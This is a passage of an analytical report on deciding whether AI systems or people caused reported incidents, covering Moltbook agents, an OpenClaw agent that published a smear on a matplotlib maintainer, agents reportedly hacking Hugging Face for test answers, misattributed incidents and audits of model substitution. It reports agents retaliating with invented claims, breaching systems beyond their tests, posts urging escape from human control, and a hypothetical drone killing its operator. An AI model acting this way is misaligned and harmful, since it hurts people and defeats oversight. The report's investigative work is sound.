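Their data also contain evidence that the agents were not acting spontaneously. Activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which they take as indirect evidence that people ran most of the agents interactively. They found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate posts, in 13.7 per cent of the agents. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

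The business-hours peak has other possible explanations. Some agents may run on laptops that their owners shut at night, and an agent that replies to people or to other agents will be most active when they are.

The popularity of some posts is also weak evidence of what agents wanted. Zhang and colleagues list four posts with scores of between about 586,000 and 731,000, all urging agents to break free of human control or otherwise manipulating them. The data included at most 27,269 agents, too few to have produced such scores by honest voting. Another agent had published code that exploited a flaw in the voting system. Three of the four posts came from a group of accounts that Li suspects had a single operator. A human campaign with inflated votes is at least as plausible an explanation for the scores as widespread admiration for rebellion among agents.

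Other researchers made different assumptions about who was posting. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) assumes that no humans are involved in the interactions. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) states that its author cannot rule out humans or simple bots. The second position is safer because the database flaw and the web requests had given people an easy way to post.

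### Changing the agents' instructions

Moltbook's changes to its instruction files came closer to an experiment, because researchers could compare the agents' behaviour before and after each change. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a data set of 1.3 million posts to examine six such changes. On 8 February, Moltbook introduced limits for new agents, and their average number of actions on their first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Around 1 March, new instructions told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent.

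The second result is more relevant to who was acting. The website can enforce a limit by blocking further actions, whatever the agent or its owner tries to do, but advice to agents not to post can work only if something reads it and behaves differently. If people had been typing most of the posts, they would have had little reason to cut back when a file meant for their agents changed. But Zerhoudi and colleagues had no comparison group and only four days of data after archive copies confirmed the new version, so the fall might have had another cause.

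The same approach can explain some of the agents' apparent unsociability. On 91.4 per cent of posts that received comments, the author never joined the discussion. Zerhoudi and colleagues point out that until March the heartbeat checklist had no step for checking replies. This omission was part of the reason for the silence, though someone reading the forum might have concluded that the agents had no interest in one another. Adding the step did not noticeably change this in the following days, however, so the models or the owners' instructions may also have contributed.

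### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

A more serious case in February 2026 also raised the question of whether a human was directing the agent. A single OpenClaw agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes how the agent then researched him and published a post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Some details in the post were invented.

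Shambaugh reconstructed the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and had published the attack eight hours in. One person could not plausibly have kept that up by hand. But the owner could have sent an instruction in a minute, so the records do not show whether anyone ordered the attack.

The owner came forward anonymously and denied telling the agent to write the attack or reading it before publication. The owner said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about it, and usually answered its messages with a few words such as "you respond, dont ask me". They said that their only correction after the attack was to tell the agent to act more professionally.

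The owner published a SOUL.md file that contained no order to attack anyone. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" that should not "stand down" if it was right. The owner did not know when some of these lines had appeared, and the file included an invitation for the agent to edit it. The aggressive tone might therefore have come from the owner, the agent or both.

Shambaugh weighed three explanations:

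| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent attacked him without instruction or approval | 75% | The long unbroken session, the speed of the research and the AI-like prose |
| The owner ordered or approved the attack | 20% | An anonymous owner whose file and story nobody can verify, and who left the agent running for six more days |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot to | 5% | No known attack of this kind had happened before |

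In the first two cases, the agent wrote the attack, so Shambaugh is 95 per cent confident that it produced the post in the thin sense of writing the text. The remaining dispute is over whether a person told it to do so. His odds are a personal judgement, though he had an unusual amount of evidence and explains how he used it.

Shambaugh supports the third explanation partly with Li's study, which he says shows that people posing as bots produced about 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. But Li's figure is the share of classified accounts that posted irregularly. It does not measure how much of the activity came from people, and an owner who prompts an agent is not posing as a bot.

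The owner's full message history and dated versions of SOUL.md would be the best evidence of whether the owner ordered the attack. Researchers could also give fresh copies of the agent the same file and the same rejection, with nobody directing them, and count how often they wrote an attack. Repeating the test without the file's combative lines would show how much those lines mattered. If none of several hundred copies attacked, the owner's story would be harder to believe. But the owner had switched between models from several companies, so the researchers would need to know which one was running that day.

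### Assuming that a human must have done it

The evidence of human interference on Moltbook can lead people to deny agents credit for things they did. Li calls the first post about consciousness too sophisticated to come from an "untrained system" and suggests that a person carefully composed it. But the agents used trained language models, which can write fluently about consciousness without help. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, Alexander reports that when he asked his own copy of Claude to take part, it made comments much like the others. This is one informal trial, but it shows that strange posts do not need a human author.

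Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, avoided both mistakes. Li credits him with finding that several viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. But he also told Fortune (2026) that agents performing tasks autonomously were "not science fiction".

By late 2026, AI companies had disclosed cases in which agents acted outside their test environments without anyone directing them to, so investigators can no longer presume that a person was responsible. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents that OpenAI had been testing. The agents broke in to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face's chief executive said that people think of governments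 and hacker groups when they hear of a cyberattack.

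## Investigations of incidents blamed on AI that was off, absent or invented

Police, officials and reporters have blamed AI systems that were switched off, had no part in the event, or never existed. Two of these mistaken accounts came from people who seemed well placed to know: a constable whose deputies had examined the scene, and a colonel in charge of testing the technology.

### The "driverless" Tesla in Spring, Texas

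On the evening of 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S ran off a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Both men in it died. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other in the back. Mark Herman, the local constable, said their position made investigators "very confident" that nobody was driving. The Associated Press's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) added that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system had been on. Fox Business was less careful and wrote that deputies believed the car was "a driverless Tesla on Autopilot".

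Tesla disputed this within ten days. Lars Moravy, its vice president of vehicle engineering, said the steering wheel was deformed, so somebody must have been sitting behind it. According to The Verge's *Tesla claims someone was in the driver’s seat in deadly Texas crash* (2021), he also said all the seat belts were unbuckled after the crash. That seemed to rule out Autopilot, which works only with belts fastened. Tesla had an interest in clearing its product, so its account needed independent confirmation.

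On 10 May, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2021), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that the car owner's home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. Its investigators had also tested a similar car on the road where the crash happened and found that Autosteer would not switch on there. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane and is one of Autopilot's two parts, along with Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages speed. In October, the NTSB concluded from the steering wheel and the car's event data recorder that both front seats were occupied at the moment of impact.

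The final report came out on 8 February 2023, almost 22 months after the crash (Fortune, 2023). The NTSB thinks the driver moved to the back seat after the crash, according to CBS News' *NTSB solves mystery of deadly Tesla crash*. The constable's evidence was sound about where the man died, but it didn't establish where he was sitting when the car crashed. Moravy's point about the belts had a similar weakness, because the recorder showed that the driver's belt was fastened at impact, and he presumably undid it afterwards to move.

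Shepardson and Jin, reporting for Reuters, quote the NTSB's finding that the data showed no use of Autopilot at any time while the man owned the car. The fire destroyed the car's onboard storage, so the finding depends on data the car had transmitted, which may be incomplete. Even so, the road test showed that Autopilot could not have switched on at that location.

Cruise control alone could have been on, but it would have held the car to about 30 miles an hour, and the car reached 67. A driver can override cruise control with the accelerator, so the speed does not prove that it was off, but the driver would then have been responsible for the speed. NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the crash to speeding and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

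### The Katy crash, with the software switched on

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, also near Houston, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had been using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *A Tesla on Autopilot plowed into a Texas home*. Less than four weeks later, NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirmed that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Tesla assistance system. But the car's data showed that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

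The software was on, but it apparently did not choose that speed. Whether it contributed to the crash depends on what would have happened without it. It may have made no difference if the driver pressed the wrong pedal, but it may have mattered a great deal if he was relying on it to turn right at the end of the road. The NTSB's findings are preliminary and it has not yet determined a probable cause, so it is too early to blame or clear the software.

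### The cheerleading "deepfakes"

A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording made or altered with AI to show a person doing something they did not do. In March 2021, prosecutors in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of using deepfakes against her daughter's rivals on a cheerleading squad. They said she had anonymously sent the coaches fake pictures and videos of the girls naked, drinking or smoking, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Bucks County woman created ‘deepfake’ videos to harass rivals* (2021).

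The story made international news. A month later, Thalen's *A ‘deepfake’ of a vaping teen* reported that experts doubted that the central video was made with AI. PhillyVoice's *Prosecutor now says mom charged with harassing daughter's teammates did not make* (2021) reported that investigators conceded in court on 14 May, nine weeks after the first reports, that the images might not have been doctored.

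Inside Edition's *Cheerleader Says Damage Already Done* quoted prosecutors as saying they were "unable to confirm the video was falsified". This is a weaker claim than Gizmodo's later report that the video was real. It was still enough to defeat the accusation against Spone, because prosecutors had to prove that someone had faked the images. The original file from the phone that recorded the video would be better evidence than an opinion about whether it looked fake.

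Spone was still convicted of harassment after prosecutors backed away from the accusation about AI. *A Bucks cheerleading mom was found guilty of harassing her daughter’s rivals* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2022) reported that the March 2022 conviction was over anonymous texts to the girls' parents. The court could find that she sent the texts without deciding how the attached video was made. Gizmodo adds that she received three years' probation, appealed, and sued the district attorney and the arresting officers for defamation. Inside Edition's statement that the charges "were dropped" is therefore misleading.

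### The drone that killed its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a conference in London held on 23 and 24 May 2023 (Air and Space Academy, *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit*). He described a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying air defences. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes told it to leave a target alone. After further training not to kill the operator, it attacked the communications tower that the operator was using to stop it.

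On 1 June, as the story spread, DroneXL (2023) reported Hamilton's account as something that had happened in "a recent US military simulation". The next day, more than a week after the talk, the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, added a notice to its website. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Tuquero (2023) found an Instagram video posted on the day of the correction that still claimed one drone "had a mind of its own".

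The correction is based on testimony rather than records. *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (Full Fact, 2023) reports a spokesperson's statement that the Air Force had run no such simulation. Full Fact could not check what the Air Force or its partners might have run. The Air Force had a reason to deny an embarrassing story, but the story had come from Hamilton's talk, and once he withdrew his account, no evidence remained that the simulation had taken place.

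Hamilton still called the outcome "plausible", and the reasoning behind it is sound. If a training process rewards a drone only for destroying targets, the drone would earn more points by disabling whoever can call off an attack. The story can illustrate that risk, but it isn't an example of a trained system behaving this way, so it doesn't belong in a count of such cases.

### The delivery app's "desperation score"

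At the start of 2026, an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be a software engineer accused an unnamed food delivery app of exploiting its drivers. The app supposedly gave each driver a "desperation score". Drivers who quickly accepted low-paying orders late at night would score highly, and the software would then stop offering them better ones. The post received 86,000 upvotes, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views.

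Casey Newton of the technology newsletter Platformer asked the Reddit user for proof. The user sent a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge with the name hidden, then an 18-page technical paper full of charts and formulas. According to Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the paper fooled Newton at first. It appeared to support everything in the post, including claims about evading regulators that seemed out of place in a paper on software design.

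Newton then asked Google's Gemini whether it had generated the badge. Google's image tools embed an invisible watermark, SynthID, which Gemini can detect. Gemini reported that Google AI had edited or generated "most or all" of the badge. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the user ended the conversation and later deleted the account. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company also found mistakes in the paper and said companies do not write such schemes down this way.

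The watermark alone was not quite conclusive, because a nervous employee might have used Google's software to remove the name from a real badge, which could also leave a watermark. The wording "most or all" makes that explanation less likely, and the paper and the user's disappearance make it less likely still. Newton could have concluded very little from the absence of a watermark, since a forger could have used another company's image generator.

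Uber Eats and DoorDash both denied what the post described, but this is weak evidence, since a guilty company would probably deny it too and delivery companies' past misconduct had helped make the post believable. Newton's checks took only a few days to show that this source's evidence was worthless, though they could not rule out that some company scores its drivers in this way. The AI system that did play a part in the affair was the image generator that helped to make the badge.

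### PromptLock

Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand money. On 27 August 2025 the security company ESET (2025) said it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock sent prewritten prompts to one of OpenAI's freely available models. The model wrote short programs to search, copy and encrypt files, and PromptLock ran them.

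ESET had found the samples on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for checking. It called PromptLock a proof of concept from the beginning and said that nobody had seen it in a real attack. Others gave a different impression. On the day of the announcement, Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, described it as found "in the wild". Mott, in a sarcastic article for Tom's Hardware, wrote that AI had convinced "at least some ransomware operators" to use local models.

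The operators were New York University researchers, doctoral candidate Md Raz and his colleagues, who had built the prototype to find out whether language models could carry out a complete attack. ESET learned of this two days after its announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. On 3 September, a week after the announcement, ESET updated its public article to say, more cautiously, that the prototype "closely resembles" the samples.

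PromptLock's AI existed and could do much of what ESET described. If the model had returned random text, the program would have had no working attack code. The mistake was to think that criminals were using it. ESET maintains that the samples are still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is a fair description of the software, but the samples should not be counted as an attack. ESET's announcement also said that PromptLock "autonomously determines" whether to steal or encrypt files. It did so using prompts that the researchers had written in advance, so they deserve some of the credit for the planning.

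### The Minab school strike

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, an air strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November.

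Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played.

These statements leave open whether AI contributed to the deaths. Maven was used in the campaign and Claude was inside Maven, but neither fact shows that Maven proposed the school as a target or that Claude processed anything about the school. Even if Maven did propose the target, a human analyst working from the same outdated intelligence might have chosen it too.

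Human approval does not rule out a causal role for the AI either. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average. Many people may have been checking in parallel, but if the software produced targets faster than they could properly check them, it could have contributed to the strike without making an error. The Pentagon could largely settle this by publishing the target's history: who or what proposed the school, from which data, what warnings followed, and how long the reviewer had to check it.

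### How incident databases decide that AI was involved

To learn how often AI causes harm, researchers commonly start with public incident databases. Human editors maintain one of these, the AI Incident Database. In 2024 it had more than 750 incidents, drawn from over 3,000 published reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is close to the replacement test, but editors rely on what their sources describe and cannot rerun the event. The AI does not have to be the main cause. Editors record allegations without deciding whether each one is true, so they should use words such as "reportedly" where the facts are uncertain.

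The guide's rules would classify several of the cases above sensibly. They normally exclude thought experiments, and they treat most security demonstrations without a victim as "issues" instead of incidents. But an editor who read only the first reports about the drone would have thought the simulation had actually been run, and could have misclassified the case despite following the rules.

*Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses language models to classify AI incidents reported in the news. A news service groups articles about the same event and tags those that mention AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini removes events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, where AI led to harm, or hazards, where it plausibly could. Both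 models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the most common label among its articles. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles.

A majority of articles is poor evidence when they all repeat the same source. Ten newspapers quoting one constable give no more information about who was driving than one does. The OECD says it does not independently verify the articles.

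The monitor also publishes a machine-written reason for each decision. OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Crash Kills Woman in Texas Home* (2026) states that the death in Katy was "directly linked to the vehicle operating under Autopilot". According to the summary beside it, the driver said he was using driving assistance, so the model turned his account of what was on into a finding about what caused the crash. The entry does not mention that he had pressed the accelerator to the floor.

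For the OECD's *AI Chatbots Posing as Humans Frustrate Consumers*, the model accepted that AI was involved because an article "explicitly described" the systems as chatbots. Customers had complained of scripted, irrelevant replies, but a call-centre worker following a script might give the same replies. The article may well have been right, but the model's stated reason contains no evidence beyond the article's description.

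The OECD's monitor correctly but narrowly classified PromptLock as a hazard. *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) lists five articles, and the models classified three as describing a hazard and two as describing an incident. One of the two stated reasons for "incident" was that the ransomware "directly causes harm", although it had no victims. If the models had classified one of the three hazard articles as an incident instead, the OECD's rule would have made the prototype an incident.

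### Whether the databases correct their entries

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days and generates the event's summary when it first adds the event. The table shows how long corrections took in the cases above.

| Mistaken claim | Who corrected it | Time after the first reports |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody was driving the Tesla in Spring | NTSB | Three weeks for the first findings, almost 22 months for the final report |
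| Spone had sent deepfakes | Prosecutors | Nine weeks |
| Criminals were using PromptLock | ESET, after hearing from the NYU researchers | One week |
| A delivery app used a "desperation score" | Platformer | A few days |
| A drone killed its operator in a simulation | Hamilton and the Air Force | One day |

A four-day limit would probably have included the correction to the drone story and perhaps the correction to the delivery app story, but none of the others. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as a separate event. So a correction could create a second entry and leave the first unchanged. The published method has no step for revising an entry when an investigation ends, though the OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

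The AI Incident Database can attach later findings to an existing entry, and Atherton and McGregor allow but do not require editors to add a dated note about them. The entry for the Spring crash, *Incident 337*, has no such note. Its title is "Tesla Model S on ACC Crashed into Tree in Texas, Killing Two People", although the NTSB concluded that adaptive cruise control (ACC) was not in use. All nine attached reports date from 2021.

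A 2026 Japanese copy of the entry, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 337*, repeats the claim. An automated classifier had filed the crash under "overreliance and unsafe use" of AI. The second revision keeps that label and adds "lack of capability or robustness". According to the entry, no person has corrected the classification. The entry now attributes more failings to the AI than before, although the NTSB published its final report in 2023.

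This one entry does not show how many others are out of date. Its description includes the word "reportedly", and some of the attached articles contain Tesla's denials, so someone who read the whole entry would learn that the facts were in dispute. A researcher who downloaded the database and only counted crashes by category would miss the dispute and add two deaths to the total for a system that was off.

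## Statistical tests of whether the model served is the model named

Anyone who tests a language model over the internet risks crediting the model the provider names with answers that another model produced. Most people use large models through an API, a service that takes in a prompt and returns text. The model runs on the provider's computers, so an evaluator sees the name and the text but not the program that produced the text. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named.

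Providers have several reasons to serve a model other than the one they name. A smaller model costs less to run, and so does a quantised one, whose numbers are stored at lower precision to save memory. A provider may send requests to another model when the named one is busy, or update the model without telling anyone. A company may also enter a specially tuned version in a public test.

Providers sometimes disclose that they have substituted one model for another. According to 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, Anthropic passed certain sensitive requests for its Fable 5 model to the less capable Opus 4.8. It notified the user and identified the answering model in the response. An evaluator who recorded only the model name in the request would still have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's answers.

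Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several models such questions 500 times each. At best, the replies named the model's family and developer, and they were useless for telling a large model from a small or compressed one. A one-line hidden instruction to claim to be Llama, Meta's model, often produced a false answer.

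### How a two-sample test works

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time, and comparing one answer with another reveals little. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two collections of answers instead. Their basic procedure has five steps:

1. Choose some prompts. They used 25 fragments of Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
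2. Collect about ten continuations per prompt from a trusted copy, such as the published model running on the auditor's own computer. Collect the same number from the service, with the same settings.
3. Measure how alike two continuations of the same prompt are, by the share of positions at which both have the same token (a word or piece of a word).
4. Calculate the distance between the two collections.
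5. Compare it with the distance that chance alone would produce.

The distance is

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the service's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets.

If the same model wrote both sets, answers from different sets should be as alike as answers from the same set, and the distance should be close to zero. Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree at 12 per cent of positions on average, two from the service at 16 per cent, and one from each at 10 per cent. The distance is then 0.12 + 0.16 − (2 × 0.10) = 0.08.

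To judge whether 0.08 is large, the auditor can pool all 500 answers, split them at random into two new sets, and recalculate the distance. The new sets differ only by chance. If the auditor does this 1,000 times and only eight of the distances reach 0.08, chance alone would produce a distance that large about 0.8 per cent of the time. An auditor who had set the limit at 1 per cent would flag the service.

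The similarity measure is crude, since one extra word at the start of an answer shifts everything after it. Gao and colleagues still needed fewer samples to detect differences with it than with the more elaborate measures they tried. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of measure to the tools an AI agent picks.

### False alarms and missed substitutions

With a 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the test wrongly flags about one honest service in 20. Its power is the chance that it flags a service that does differ. At that limit, with ten samples per prompt, the median power was 77.4 per cent against compressed models and models with a hidden statistical watermark, so the test typically missed nearly a quarter of them.

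In a separate trial, the test detected every swap between unrelated models. Within the Llama family, however, it distinguished the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion one only 75 per cent of the time. This matters because a cheaper model from the same family is an obvious choice for a provider that wants to save money unnoticed.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that nine companies ran in summer 2024, all offering Llama models. The test flagged 11, including all four of Perplexity's. They limited the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent, at which 31 services running the named model would produce about 0.3 false alarms on average, so chance is a very poor explanation for 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The team released its code and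 data.

A flagged service may still be running the named model. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did, but Perplexity's answers were also less varied than the original's. A service running the right model could produce that pattern if it ignored the requested level of randomness.

### Methods that miss compressed models

Cai and colleagues tried several detection methods on quantised models, which are hard to catch because they behave so much like the originals.

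| Method | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | Tell four models from their compressed versions | About 50% correct, the same as guessing |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B and a compressed version on a general-knowledge test | 78.2% and 77.8% |
| Turn off randomness and look for identical answers | 100 prompts to commercial services and local copies | No exact matches, even for the same model |
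| Two-sample test | Mix 20% compressed answers into genuine ones | About 5% power, no better than its false-alarm rate |

The classifier's approach can work, since earlier researchers had used it to tell unrelated models apart about 98 per cent of the time. The same model may not give identical answers on different chips and software, because they round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change one word and everything after it.

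Cai and colleagues also found that, even without mixing, the two-sample test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, far below Gao and colleagues' median. The two teams estimated the role of chance differently, which may explain part of the gap.

Some APIs also return the probability the model gave to each token. These numbers are much more sensitive to a change of model, but many providers withhold them, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison.

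### Services that substitute only some requests

A provider that swaps the model on one request in ten saves less money but is much harder to catch. If the substitute's answers always gave it away, the chance of seeing at least one in m requests would be

1 − (1 − ε)^m,

where ε is the share of requests the provider diverts. Reaching a 95 per cent chance would take 29 requests if the provider diverted 10 per cent of them, and 59 if it diverted 5 per cent. Halving the rate roughly doubles the work. If the two models' answers overlap so much that none is a giveaway, the number of requests grows with 1/ε², and halving the rate quadruples the work.

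Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, tried to tell models apart by asking for random digits and strings, which different models produce with different biases. When a service diverted 30 per cent of requests to another model, their method, IRIS, detected it 85 per cent of the time on average using 80 requests, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of audits. That average excludes 54 of the 272 pairs of models they tried, many of them close relatives, because they were too hard to distinguish.

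They also compared providers that offered the same open model, and could distinguish 14 of the 15 pairs. They attribute this to differences in compression and in the software that runs the model. An auditor who treated every detectable difference as substitution would therefore accuse almost every provider.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test around this problem. The auditor runs a copy of the named model and calculates how improbable each of the service's answers is under it:

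score = (improbability of the answer − improbability expected) ÷ standard deviation.

An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces some answers with very high scores. The test first adjusts for the overall shift, then counts the answers that still score above 3. If the scores followed a perfect bell curve, about 0.3 of 200 answers would be above 3 on average. The researchers ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and flagged a service only if its count exceeded a limit that allowed for all of them. The limits were between five and eight answers in 200.

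The test's false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent on 26 apparently honest services. With 200 requests, it caught a 10 per cent substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 trials. When Mei and colleagues recalibrated Gao's test and a newer one to tolerate the same honest variation, neither caught any substitutions in their trials.

Allowing for too few honest settings can also make the test flag an honest provider. When the researchers left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27 per cent of audits. It rarely detected one substitute, the previous release of the same model on its developer's platform. When that model wrote long answers, the test detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of them diverted to it.

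### Audits of resellers

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their main models, so outside auditors have no trusted copy to run and usually use the company's official API as the reference instead. *KBF* (2026) uses the API to find questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, then puts the same questions to a reseller. It caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and wrongly flagged none of 16 genuine services, at a cost of about $0.67 per audit even for GPT-6 Astra. With only 16 genuine services tested, though, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 17 per cent.

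This kind of audit can show that a reseller's answers differ from the official ones, but not what the company runs behind its official API. If the company updates its model between the auditor's queries to the official API and those to the reseller, an honest reseller will look dishonest, so the auditor should query both at the same time.

Resellers do well where the official services are expensive or unavailable. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 similar unofficial services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

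Researchers audited eight models at each of three services in late 2025. A fingerprinting program, which compares answers to set questions with those of known models, matched 11 of the 24 to a model other than the one named. On services whose models the researchers knew, the same program wrongly flagged 3 per cent of correctly named models and missed 5 per cent of substitutes. False flags at that rate would account for about one of the 11 mismatches.

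The program is less reliable at identifying which model was served instead. It identified the "GPT-5" at two services as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, and a model that small should have done far worse. They may have been running a stronger model missing from the program's list, or a mix of several models.

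Gemini 2.5 Flash's fingerprint matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84 per cent on the official API to about 37 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. If so, customers got the model they had paid for, but it answered much less accurately. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) notes that commercial monitoring services already list reduced reasoning as one way resellers degrade a model.

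None of this shows that the 187 papers are wrong, because the audit covered only three of the services and took place after many of the experiments. But their authors would struggle to prove which model they tested.

Another audit covered ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one account. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained a classifier on answers from the official models and applied it to 275 answers per model from each gateway. It recognised 97 per cent of the official GPT-5's answers as GPT-5's. Nine gateways offered GPT-5, and the share of their answers recognised as GPT-5's ranged from 13 to 97 per cent, with three gateways below half.

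A figure of 13 per cent is hard to explain innocently. One gateway's 48 per cent is more ambiguous, because the gateway might have sent half the requests to another model or added a hidden instruction that changed the style of every response.

### Llama 4 on a public leaderboard

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, a version of it ranked second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. People who tried the downloadable version noticed that it lacked the chatty, emoji-filled style of the one on the leaderboard.

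The ranked version was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. But Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its scores.

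LMArena replied in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clear that the model was customised to please human voters. LMArena changed its policies, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and added the public version to the leaderboard. The Decoder (2025) found that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted. The public version ranked below rivals already months old.

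The votes were for the tuned model, and the leaderboard named it accurately. People mistakenly credited a different model with those votes, much as viewers of Tesla's 2016 video credited the cars on sale with a drive by a specially prepared one. Meta had published the other version, so anyone could run it on the same prompts and see the difference without subtle statistics.

### Providers that recognise a test

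These tests all assume that the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest provider could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks and send the matches to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Nate allegedly used its list of investors' email addresses in a similar way.

Gao and colleagues' procedure is easy for a provider to spot, because few customers send the same 25 Wikipedia fragments ten times each. Requests for random digits are also unusual. Mei and colleagues' test should be harder to recognise, because it sends each prompt only once and takes many of its prompts from real conversations. An auditor could make a test harder still to recognise by resending a company's own past requests from ordinary accounts over several weeks.

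A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's answers to fingerprinting questions, and Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite work showing that this can fool an audit. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges on their price lists, but a badge applies only to the requests tested, at the time of the test. Attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of which program ran, could cover other requests, but the provider has to offer it.

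Researchers who have to use a reseller can still make later checks possible. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the service's address and the date, repeating a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, and publishing the raw answers. Four of the 17 services they found have already closed, so only stored answers from those services can still be tested.

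## Supervised runs and records that show which system acted

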